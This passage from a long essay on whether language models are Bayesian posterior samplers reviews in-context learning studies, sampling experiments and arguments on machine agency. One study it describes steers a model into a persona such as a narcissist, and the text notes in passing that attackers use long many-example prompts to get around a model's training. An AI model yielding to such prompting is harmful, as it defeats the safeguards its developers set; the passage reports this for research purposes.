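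The researchers fitted α, β and γ to some of the trained networks and predicted the forecasts of the rest. The fit was close across 72 combinations of task type, network width, prompt length and dimension, each covering 11 training runs, with a mean R² of 0.97 for regression and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. The model also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Its weak point is the measure of complexity, because in three classification conditions the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit.

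The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for two million steps and saw it move only towards ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks approach both predictors during training, and the memorising one faster. They infer that the networks would probably end up memorising after very long training, but they did not train for long enough to see this. Carroll and colleagues leave the question open.

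Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian once the account includes a preference for simple solutions. The experiment fixes both candidate priors in advance, which matters because someone could call almost any behaviour Bayesian by picking the prior after seeing the forecasts. Two candidates may be too few, however. Park and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of Markov chains in 2024 and needed four predictors to describe what their networks did. Each predictor either memorises or generalises, and it uses either how often each token has occurred or how often each token has followed each other token. A predictor that counts only occurrences ignores order, so for a Markov chain it falls short of exact Bayes under either prior.

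### Recovering a prior from rollouts

Aswadi and colleagues point out that comparing single forecasts is limited because different posteriors can give the same forecast. With the two training urns and a prompt of 5 reds in 10 draws, the memorising posterior is split evenly between 20% and 80% red, while the generalising posterior has a single peak around 50%. Both give a probability of 0.5 that the next draw is red, but they differ over longer sequences. The probability that the next two draws are both red is 0.34 under the memorising posterior and 0.27 under the generalising one.

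Aswadi and colleagues therefore use whole rollouts, a method called *predictive Monte Carlo*. They trained a transformer on sequences of coin tosses in which every bias was equally likely, then gave it 32 tosses containing 5 ones. They sampled many continuations of this prompt and calculated the share of ones in each completed sequence. A rollout from an exact posterior predictive behaves as if a single coin, drawn from the posterior, had produced it, so the share of ones in a long rollout approximates that coin's bias. The distribution of these shares across rollouts then approximates the posterior.

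The exact posterior in this case is Beta(6, 28), with mean 0.18 and standard deviation 0.06. The shares from the rollouts followed it closely. When the rollouts started from an empty prompt, the shares spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, matching the prior. This is more direct evidence for the posterior-sampler description than a match between single forecasts, because it measures what the network produces when it samples.

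The method gave similar results for urns, regressions and Markov chains, though the match was looser for Markov chains. Networks trained on four or eight tasks had priors concentrated on those tasks. The recovered posteriors also showed the shift to generalising as the number of training tasks grew, and generalisation that appeared and then faded during training. For urns with prompts of 16 draws, the shift was visible in the posteriors but not in single forecasts. The method assumes that the sequences a network generates are close to exchangeable in the long run, as de Finetti's theorem requires, and nobody has verified this for these networks.

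### Sources with shared structure

Predicting urn draws and coin flips takes little more than counting past outcomes. Feder and Urbanke built sources with up to 64 tokens in which evidence about one part of the source bears on another. They measured loss in bits and compared each network with an exact Bayesian predictor that is given the family of sources and the prior.

In one family, each sequence comes from a new Markov chain whose rows all favour the same hidden set of tokens, so what followed one token is evidence about what will follow another. The researchers tested forecasts made when the current token had just appeared for the first time. A predictor that learned each row separately would have no data for the current row and would give all 64 tokens equal probability. After 64 tokens, in one setting, the transformer's forecast was 0.793 bits better than this uniform forecast. Eight-layer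 networks stayed within 0.015 bits of exact Bayes in every setting. In another family, the rows share no favourites and the uniform forecast is correct, and a transformer trained on that family forecast almost uniformly.

They also measured the benefit of copying, or raising the probability of the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared. To isolate this benefit, they trained a second transformer on shuffled sequences, from which it could learn how common each token was but nothing about order. In one setting, using order reduced loss on the next token after 64 tokens by 0.262 bits for the exact predictor and 0.263 for the transformer. Where order carried no information, using it made both predict slightly worse.

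Deeper structure needed larger networks. In the hardest family, each of 16 labels stands for a pair of symbols that evolve independently, and the table matching labels to pairs changes with every sequence. The researchers compared the loss per token, after 1,024 tokens, with that of a predictor that is given the source:

| Predictor | Extra loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
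| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers with more training, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Exact Bayesian predictor | 0.038 |

The two-layer networks apparently had not found the pairs. Feder and Urbanke changed network size, amount of training and training schedule together, so we can't tell from the comparison which change made the difference. Their largest network had 26 million parameters. They caution that a matching loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior.

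### Posteriors inside the network

Other researchers have looked for the posterior in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences generated by hidden Markov models. An ideal predictor of these sequences keeps a posterior, which the paper calls a *belief state*, over the hidden Markov model's current state.

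One of their examples is a process that endlessly repeats a zero, a one and a random digit. A predictor that starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" can infer that the random digit comes next. If it sees "10" instead, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed zero or the fixed one. In both cases the predictor gives zero and one a probability of 0.5 each, but its belief states differ. After "01", for example, the digit following the random one must be a zero.

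If a transformer tracks belief states, its activations should distinguish them even when they give the same next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues tested this on a process with 36 belief states, many of which share a forecast. They fitted a linear map from the activations to the exact posteriors. Distances between the recovered belief states agreed well with the exact distances (R² of 0.95) and poorly with distances between next-token forecasts (0.31). For another process, the exact posteriors form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle, and the same method recovered that fractal. When the researchers shuffled which posterior belonged to which prompt, the fitted points clustered at the centre of the triangle, so the linear map alone could not have produced the fractal.

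Such a map shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether six open-weight language models use it. They prompted the models with 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. The best linear maps recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then overwrote the part of the activations that the map had identified. The language models' forecasts stayed about as accurate as before when the replacement encoded the right posterior, and became much worse when it encoded an unrelated one.

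Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were typically about as good as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens. For most combinations of model and process, a linear readout from an intermediate layer gave better forecasts than the model's own output. A program that samples from such a model draws from the output forecast, so its samples can be further from the exact Bayesian answer than the readout's forecast is.

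### Outside the training distribution

Transformers made the same mistakes as exact Bayes in two tests by Feder and Urbanke, even though log loss barely constrains forecasts for sequences unlike the training data. They trained a network on sources in which a fixed table mapped 64 labels to pairs of symbols, then tested it with the labels scrambled. An exact Bayesian predictor with the training prior never recovers, because its prior contains no source with the scrambled table. After 1,024 tokens from the more structured of the test sources, its loss was still 2.299 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source, and the transformer's was 2.309 higher.

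In the other test, the source changed after 256 tokens, which never happened in training. The Bayesian predictor adapts slowly because it still treats the old tokens as evidence about the new source, and the transformer's loss followed the same curve. Changing both symbols' transition tables raised the transformer's loss by 0.350 bits per token after 1,024 tokens, about twice the 0.173 bits for changing one. Any predictor that handles the two symbols separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the matching curves are stronger evidence that the transformer behaves like the Bayesian predictor.

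Other networks have departed from exact Bayes on unfamiliar prompts. Aswadi and colleagues took a network trained on eight regression tasks and gave it a prompt from a new task. The posterior they recovered from the network matched neither the memorising posterior nor the generalising one, and they don't know whether the network or their method caused the mismatch. Kang and colleagues compared a prior-data fitted network with a Gaussian process on house prices in Sacramento, and the two agreed closely except in areas with no nearby sales. In their simulations, networks that normalised their attention weights remained stable on datasets larger than those in training, but networks without this normalisation failed.

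For small transformers, the second premise holds approximately on data like the training data. The departures follow a pattern. Networks that are too small miss hidden structure, and the variety of tasks and length of training influence which prior a network ends up with. Nobody has written down the sources or prior for large language models, so researchers can usually test only whether the models' forecasts are consistent with one another, as a Bayesian predictor's would be.

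## Whether large language models hold coherent beliefs and sample from them

A large language model could make forecasts that are consistent with one another and still produce outputs that don't match the probabilities it assigns, or the ones it states when asked. Researchers have tested separately whether models' forecasts are consistent and whether their outputs match those probabilities.

### The martingale property

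In the two-player example, the forecast probability of a good move after one good move is 0.757. Suppose the predictor samples the next move from this forecast instead of observing it. With probability 0.757 the sampled move is good, and the forecast for the move after that rises to 0.806. With probability 0.243 the sampled move is bad, and the forecast falls to 0.606. The average is 0.757 × 0.806 + 0.243 × 0.606, which is 0.757 again. A sampled move gives the predictor no new information, so on average it shouldn't change the forecast.

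This requirement is the *martingale property*, and Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used it to test language models. For observed items z₁ to zₙ, it reads:

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k ≥ 1

The left side is the forecast for the next item. We estimate the right side by letting the model generate k − 1 items, recording its forecast for the item after them, and averaging the forecasts over many runs.

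Their example is a company testing a new headache drug against ibuprofen on 100 patients. Halfway through, the company has a language model generate data for the other 50, repeats this many times, and uses the average result to decide whether to continue the trial. The order of the patients carries no information, but if the model violates the martingale property, its prediction for a patient depends on whether the company generates that patient first or last. Generating data can then shift the drug's estimated effect even though no new patient has taken it. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

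The property follows from exchangeability, so it applies only where order carries no information. In ordinary prose, the forecasts for the next word and the tenth word from now should differ. A violation on coin flips shows that the model doesn't treat the flips as exchangeable. It could still be Bayesian about a wider set of sources, including documents where a list of flips ends and other text begins. Falck and colleagues allow for this by assuming the model has a small probability of leaving the task at each step. If that probability is 1%, it leaves in 22% of rollouts of 25 items and in 63% of rollouts of 100. They therefore focus on short rollouts and remove outliers.

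### Three experiments on older models

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 (7B), Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from 2023 or earlier. The first experiment used coin flips with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The second used numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The third described patients in words, half of whom had a symptom. The probability of disease was 0.7 with the symptom and 0.3 without it.

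The researchers sampled many rollouts from each prompt and computed two statistics. One measures whether the average generated value drifts between the start and end of a rollout. The other measures whether a generated item affects the next item more than it affects later ones, which cannot happen if all the items come from one fixed source. They ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian predictor to measure how much both statistics vary by chance.

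| Data | Items in prompt | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, except GPT-4 at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Normal distribution, mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear departures for every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients described in words | 80 | 40 | Departures for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

GPT-4 did worse on the coin flips than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the larger GPT-3. The paper suggests instruction tuning as a possible reason, since GPT-3 had none.

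A third statistic measures uncertainty. Each rollout implies an estimate of the coin's bias, and for a Bayesian predictor the spread of these estimates roughly halves when the number of observed flips quadruples. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few flips. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results do rule out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but it is harder to judge from a pass-or-fail test whether in-context learning is approximately Bayesian.

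### What the violations cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors and measure how much log loss the departures add. Suppose the exact forecast of heads is 0.6, and the model gives 0.5 when the earlier flips come in one order and 0.7 when they come in another. Averaged over the two orders, the model is exactly right. In either order alone, it loses about 0.03 bits per flip to the exact predictor. In general:

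average loss over orders = loss of the averaged forecast + cost of order

where both losses are in excess of the exact predictor's, and the last term is zero only if reordering never changes the forecast.

After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per flip relative to the exact predictor, and Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.011. With four symbols, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The researchers mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into the models' forecasts to prevent infinite losses. They also tested a simpler rule, which forecasts each symbol at its observed frequency. After four flips, the 7B model's order-averaged forecast was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the frequency rule. After 256 flips, the two rules give nearly the same forecast, so the comparison can't show which one the model matches better. The match was looser for regression, where the 7B model lost 0.131 bits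 on the next digit after 100 pairs of numbers, and 0.318 bits when there were two inputs.

Much of the sensitivity to order came from the way transformers encode each token's position. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each example, the variance of the 7B model's forecasts across orders fell by a factor of about 21, although its loss rose slightly. They also trained small transformers on coin flips. The version without position encoding gave the same forecast for every order, as its design guarantees, but versions using each of four standard encodings did not.

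All these measurements are of forecasts one step ahead, whereas Falck and colleagues looked at rollouts. The two sets of results are compatible because log losses add up over a sequence. A gap of 0.02 bits at each of 100 steps would come to 2 bits. A sequence from the exact predictor would then typically be four times as probable under that predictor as under the model, and a few sequences would be enough to distinguish them. So a model can be close to Bayesian at every step and still produce rollouts that fail a test for exact coherence. Chlon and colleagues say that their experiments are not evidence that transformers are literal posterior samplers.

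### Priors and memory in coin flips

Researchers can also use coin flips to estimate a model's prior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads. Stating in the prompt how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated frequency somewhat better, especially for coins that always or never landed on heads.

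Listing actual flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips already improved the forecasts considerably, though even 100 did not remove the error. To study the updating itself, the researchers used sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway. They compared the models with a Bayesian predictor that multiplies its old counts by a number γ before adding each new flip. With γ = 1 it remembers everything, as an exact predictor for a fixed coin would. The best fits were well below 1:

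| Model | Fitted γ | Effective memory, 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11 flips |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8 flips |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 2 flips |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 flips |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as local Bayesian updating with a slight discount and attribute most of the error to poor priors. But a memory of two flips is more than a slight discount. A memory that short would make sense for predicting text whose source may change partway through, as often happens on the web, and the source did change in these sequences.

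Discounting also shows that the martingale property is necessary for exchangeable Bayesian prediction but not sufficient. If the forecast of heads is *f* and the discounted counts add up to *S*, the next flip changes the forecast by

(flip − f) / (γS + 1)

with the flip counted as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. An imagined flip is heads with probability *f*, so the average change is zero and the predictor passes the martingale test. Yet its forecasts depend on order, because recent flips count for more. Its rollouts are odd too. For a Bayesian predictor the changes shrink as the counts grow, and the forecast settles at some coin's bias. With γ below 1 the changes don't shrink in this way, so the forecast wanders until it sticks near 0 or 1, and the rollout ends in a long run of heads or tails.

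The form of the question can distort these tests, because a model might tend to output a particular word or letter regardless of the coin. *BayesBench* (2026), which tests belief updating over several turns, has models answer only "A" or "B" and varies which letter stands for heads.

### Sudden changes of hypothesis

A model could instead pick the most probable source and forecast as if that source were certain, which statisticians call *model selection*, rather than average over sources. In the two-player example, it would forecast 0.9 after one good move instead of 0.757, and every rollout would continue as the careful player.

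Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, argue that GPT-3.5 does something like this. They showed it sequences that repeat a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced them. For short sequences, GPT-3.5 was confident that the process was random. Past a certain length, it quickly became confident that the process was non-random. When generating flips, it likewise switched from random-looking output to repeating the pattern exactly. They take these sharp changes as evidence for selection, reasoning that averaging would produce gradual changes.

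Averaging can be just as sudden, though. A fair coin gives each flip a probability of 0.5, and a source that always follows the pattern gives it a probability of 1, so each flip that fits doubles the odds in favour of the pattern. If its prior odds are one in a million, its posterior is 12% after 17 flips, 51% after 20 and 89% after 23. An exact Bayesian predictor would therefore also show a sharp transition, so we can't tell from the transition which of the two the model is doing.

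A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), derives such curves directly from posterior odds, with no selection step. The researchers studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes on a persona, such as a narcissist. They put up to 128 questions in the prompt, answered as the persona would, and measured the probability that the next answer would also fit the persona. They also used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed direction to the network's activations. The direction is the average difference between the activations for text that fits the persona and text that doesn't.

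If both methods work by changing the posterior, their effects should add up on the scale of log odds:

log odds of persona = log prior odds + shift from steering + evidence from examples

Here the shift from steering is proportional to the steering strength and doesn't depend on the prompt. The evidence grows as N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities across five personas. The formula also predicts where a small change in steering or in the number of examples will suddenly change the model's behaviour. This matters for safety because attackers use long prompts of this kind to get around a model's training.

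The correlation is weaker evidence for beliefs than it looks, since a formula with several fitted numbers can match many S-shaped curves. It is more informative that the effects of steering and examples add up, because we wouldn't expect two unrelated mechanisms to combine so simply. The formula is also only approximately Bayesian. Under exact Bayes, independent examples should contribute equal amounts of evidence on average, so the total should grow in proportion to N. Under the formula, if α were 0.5, quadrupling the examples would only double the evidence.

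### Asking for a random draw

Over many draws, the frequencies of sampled tokens match the model's probabilities only at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. *Top-p* sampling, a common way to exclude tokens, keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability. If token A has a probability of 0.7 and token B has 0.3, B never appears when the chosen total is 0.6.

The token probabilities can also disagree with what the model states in words. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to draw from stated distributions, in 200 separate calls at temperature 1:

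| Requested probabilities | Observed frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.01 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1.00, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

GPT-4o avoided the outcomes with zero probability in the last row but did not split its answers evenly among the others. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and it gave 37 in 52% of calls when told not to pick 42. Yet it could describe the requested distributions almost perfectly in a single call. Jang and colleagues measured the error by *total variation distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The error averaged 0.03 for descriptions and 0.52 for samples across five tasks.

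Raising the temperature cannot fix this. For some requests, the scores of the two leading tokens differed by more than 14. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2. A temperature of 17 would also make thousands of irrelevant tokens likely.

Other models show the same gap. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could tell which coin had produced a set of flips but could not produce flips with a requested bias. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands on heads with probability 0.005. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678, although it could usually identify the distribution and its parameters. Their best training-free method removed only 19% of the error.

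Training helped more. Arabi and colleagues generated many answers to the same request and rewarded each answer according to how rare it was among the others, compared with how often it should appear:

reward = 2 × (requested probability − frequency among the other answers)

If an answer should appear 30% of the time and 50% of the other answers match it, its reward is −0.4, and training makes it less likely. After one to three hours of training on a graphics processor, the probability of heads for the same coin was 0.041, which is still eight times too high but much closer than before. Sampling also improved for kinds of distribution not used in training.

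Part of the problem comes from post-training. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five requests. The average distance from the requested distribution was about 0.2 for each base model and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the tuned ones. But all three base models still failed on both of the uneven distributions over five options.

Models also do better when they can see their earlier draws. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that 10 of 11 models failed every statistical test when they produced each sample in a separate call, but did better when they wrote many samples in one output. The paper attributes the improvement to conditioning on earlier samples. A model that has just written several heads can write tails to make the overall frequencies look right, even though the draws are then not independent.

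Bigelow and colleagues found this kind of correction in 2023. They asked GPT-3.5 for sequences of 50 flips with a given probability of tails. The share of tails in each sequence was roughly as requested but varied less than it would for a real coin, and long runs of the same outcome were too rare. People asked to invent coin flips make the same mistake, known as the gambler's fallacy. A simple rule that steers the average of the last five flips back towards the target reproduced part of the pattern. Under this rule, with a target of 0.5, four tails in the last five flips lower the probability of another to 0.2.

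Whether these are failures depends on what the model is forecasting. After a request for random coin flips, an exact posterior predictive for human text would continue as the writers of such text do. Many of them make up the flips, so its output would not match a fair coin's. Asked for a random number, it would likewise reproduce people's favourites. A mismatch with the requested distribution therefore doesn't refute the claim that a model samples from its forecast of the text, but it does show that the samples are a poor guide to what the model can state about the coin.

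The difference matters when researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions as people of various backgrounds. They asked each persona the same question 50 times, and for 57% of the persona-question pairs the model gave the same answer every time. The distance between the pooled answers and real survey results was 0.46. Asking the model instead to estimate how the population would answer reduced the distance to 0.22.

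### Samples that lean towards an ideal

Samples can also be biased towards what is good or desirable. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 45. One version of the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave better grades to longer hours, another gave better grades to shorter hours, and a control version had no grades. The researchers then asked GPT-4 either for the average or for the first number that came to mind. Its averages were close to the true mean, but its samples shifted towards the hours with better grades.

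They call the part of a sample that reflects what is common *descriptive* and the part that reflects an ideal *prescriptive*. To look for the prescriptive part in familiar subjects, they asked GPT-4 for the average amount, the ideal amount and a spontaneous number, which served as the sample, for things like hours of television a day. At temperature zero, it gave an average of 3.5 hours, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 2.5. In the main experiment, the sample was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 subjects.

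That count is weak evidence. Many of the recorded samples are close to 3 whatever the question, including 3.7 for calories in a day, which suggests that GPT-4 often answered a different question from the one the researchers intended. The ideal was zero for more than half of the subjects, so almost any small number would fall on the ideal side. The glubbing experiment doesn't have this problem, because it reversed the ideal while keeping the hours the same.

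The final version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), has a wider scope. A summary of it, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports the same lean across 500 concepts and 15 models, and a stronger one in larger and instruction-tuned models. In a medical example, GPT-4, acting as a doctor, recommended recovery times shorter than its own stated average significantly more often than expected by chance.

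A preference for good outcomes is one possible explanation, but prediction could also produce the lean. The web contains a lot of advice, and someone asked for a number of hours may give a recommended one. Psychologists have found that the numbers people think of first are also a mixture of the common and the ideal, so a good predictor of human answers would reproduce that mixture. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but they do show that we can't read a model's samples as its estimate of how often things happen, even when it can give the correct average.

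### What a sample reports

Even in the best case, a single sample is weak evidence of a belief. If a base model at temperature 1 writes "tails", its forecast of tails might have been 0.3 or 0.7. Only the frequencies over many draws from the same prompt show which. A person who thought tails had a 30% chance and wanted to report that would say "30%" rather than say "tails" three times out of ten.

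The forecast is also about text. Sampling a base model many times shows how probable it makes each continuation. On simple counting tasks, these probabilities are close to Bayesian ones at each step, though the model may start from a poor prior and discount older evidence. Over long rollouts, the small errors accumulate. The second premise therefore holds as an approximation for some tasks, and researchers have tested it mostly on models much smaller or older than those now in wide use.

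The frequencies of a post-trained model's outputs need not even reflect its predictions about text, because its training no longer rewards prediction alone. GPT-4o showed its understanding of a 70/30 split by writing "0.70" and "0.30". Those numbers were also sampled tokens, but they conveyed the split through their meaning, regardless of how often GPT-4o would have written them.

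## What separates a choice from a random draw

The argument's third premise is that a draw from a belief distribution is a report of a belief, not a choice. Whether it could be a choice is a philosophical question, and Keshet argues that it could not.

### Keshet's argument

Keshet's subject is moral responsibility, meaning who can properly receive praise or blame. The argument has four steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
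2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take actions as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack both capacities, so they lack free will in this sense.

So transformer-based systems are not morally responsible for their outputs.

To support the first step, Keshet compares someone who deliberately deceives others with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame the deceiver, whose act expresses a commitment to a course of action, but we don't usually blame the person having the seizure, whose movements express no such commitment.

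*Intentionality* is the philosophical term for being about something. A person who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought about the dog, and the thought has that meaning for the person thinking it. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people built the thermometer and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A person who thinks there is a dog when there isn't one is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is only faulty.

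Keshet uses the example of a promise to explain how people own their actions. Someone who intends to keep a promise sees the future action as one they have committed to. They can later recognise whether they kept the promise, and can acknowledge or repudiate the commitment. On this account, free will consists of abilities like these. A person who weighs competing reasons and acts on their best judgment acts freely, even if someone else could have predicted the result.

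The argument depends most on its fourth step. Keshet describes a transformer as a learned mapping from input tokens to output probabilities, trained to capture statistical regularities and not truth. Keshet then draws on John Searle's 1980 argument that manipulating symbols by formal rules isn't enough for understanding them, and on Stevan Harnad's 1990 question of how symbols defined only by other symbols could have any meaning beyond what outsiders read into them. Keshet applies the same doubts to models that take in images and sound, because these models often rely too heavily on text and hallucinate as a result. As for ownership, Keshet says that a transformer has no unified perspective from which to endorse or disown an output.

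Keshet argues that sampling different outputs from the same prompt doesn't amount to choosing, because randomness varies the output without making the model its author. Keshet extends this conclusion to reasoning models. Such a model may write several candidate explanations and keep the most frequent one, but Keshet considers this statistical selection because the model doesn't understand the candidates as competing reasons.

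Keshet answers four objections in an appendix. One is based on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. According to this objection, a system is an agent if the strategy works on it. Keshet replies that the strategy's success shows how we model the system, not whether its states mean anything to it. *Functionalists* object that causal roles define mental states, so any system with the right organisation has them. Keshet replies that equivalent input–output behaviour doesn't establish meaning or ownership.

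*Compatibilists* hold that an action can be both free and fully caused, provided that the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but denies that transformers meet the condition, because statistical correlations govern their behavior. The remaining objection is that models write sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may argue in one context that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding.

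### What this implies about sampling

Even if every step of Keshet's argument is sound, its conclusion concerns responsibility, not goal pursuit. A cat stalking a bird changes course when the bird moves, because the cat's movements depend on what they will achieve, yet nobody holds the cat morally responsible. A language model could likewise pursue a goal without intrinsic intentionality or any capacity to make promises. The argument therefore does not directly support the claim that language models pursue no goals.

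The step about randomness also proves less than the paper's title suggests. Adding random draws to a system doesn't make it an agent, but a system that draws at random may still be one. A footballer who picks a corner at random for a penalty kick, so that the goalkeeper can't anticipate it, is still the author of the kick. Keshet's case against authorship rests on meaning and ownership and depends little on sampling, so it would apply unchanged to greedy decoding, which involves no random draw.

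In many contexts the draw also has little effect on the outcome. Suppose a chess position allows 30 legal moves and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.98. The computation that produced this probability has already nearly determined the move. If anything in the process is a choice, it is more likely to be this computation than the draw.

Keshet describes transformers as input–output mappings, but a complete physical theory of the brain might also be a mapping, from a person's history and present sensations to the probabilities of their next movements. If being describable this way ruled out authorship, it would rule it out for people too. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so some mappings must be compatible with it. The argument then depends on what transformers' mappings lack. One candidate is symbol grounding, but Harnad's problem applies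 most clearly to models trained only on text. For models with cameras and microphones, Keshet relies on measured weaknesses that better training might reduce.

The paper also states that developers use sampling only after training. That is true of training on log loss, but reinforcement learning samples from the model during training and adjusts its probabilities based on how those samples score. Statistical regularities in human text therefore don't fully explain the resulting probabilities.

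Keshet's argument is also hard to reconcile with the third premise's other claim, that a model's outputs report beliefs. If a model's states have only derived intentionality, it has no beliefs of its own to report. Its outputs could still report beliefs in the derived sense in which a thermometer reports the temperature, but in that sense a chess program also chooses its moves. The premise requires a sense of "belief" that applies to language models and a sense of "choice" that doesn't, and Keshet's distinction doesn't provide both.

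### "Just a next-token predictor"

In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander responds to a common, simpler argument against machine agency, that a language model just predicts the next token. He objects that this confuses levels of description. Evolution selected human genes for survival and reproduction, but a person solving a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Alexander also cites predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn addition partly because it correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but once the child has learned it, the child is simply adding.

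Next-token prediction may likewise have shaped a language model even if it doesn't describe the computations inside it. Alexander's example is a study by Anthropic researchers, which found that Claude predicts where a line of text will break in a way that the phrase "next-token predictor" would not suggest. The model represents the number of characters in the line as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and it compares lengths by, in effect, rotating such curves.

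The objection works against anyone who concludes from the training objective that a model cannot reason or plan. It is weaker against the posterior-sampler argument, which also concerns how the model produces its output. A brain's forecasts of its sensations are separate from the movements it produces, whereas a base model's output is drawn at random from its forecast of the next token. The model could therefore do arithmetic or represent plans internally and still use them only to forecast text.

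### Three accounts of choosing

Whether a forecaster of this kind can choose depends on what choosing is. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whom Keshet cites for the compatibilist objection, hold that an agent controls an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons, meaning that it would have produced a different action if there had been good reason to. For example, a driver who takes the bridge meets this condition if she would have taken the tunnel on hearing that the bridge was closed.

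Language models pass a behavioural version of this test whenever relevant facts in the prompt change the answer. If a prompt adds that a guest is allergic to nuts, a capable model will usually suggest a different dessert. Keshet also requires the system to recognise the allergy as a reason. With predictors, the test may instead detect the responsiveness of a simulated character, since a base model might change the dessert only because a writer who knew about the allergy would have done so. The test for goal pursuit is narrower, because the relevant reason has to be the effect of the output itself.

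David Velleman's account poses the most difficulty for the third premise. Keshet cites Velleman for the idea that agents take their actions as their own, but Velleman also holds that an intention is a kind of belief. Someone who intends to leave at six expects to leave at six, and this expectation helps cause them to leave. If so, the same state can be both a belief and a decision. A sampler's forecast is somewhat similar. When a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the program writes "yes" nine times out of ten because of that forecast.

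A person who intends to leave, however, has already settled on leaving, while a forecast of 0.757 leaves the outcome open until the draw. Velleman's agents act on their expectations because they want their behaviour to make sense to them. In a language model, a separate program turns the forecast into text, and the model's training gave it no reason to prefer forecasts that come true in this way. Velleman's theory therefore doesn't show that sampling is choosing, but it does undermine the assumption that a report of belief can't also be a choice.

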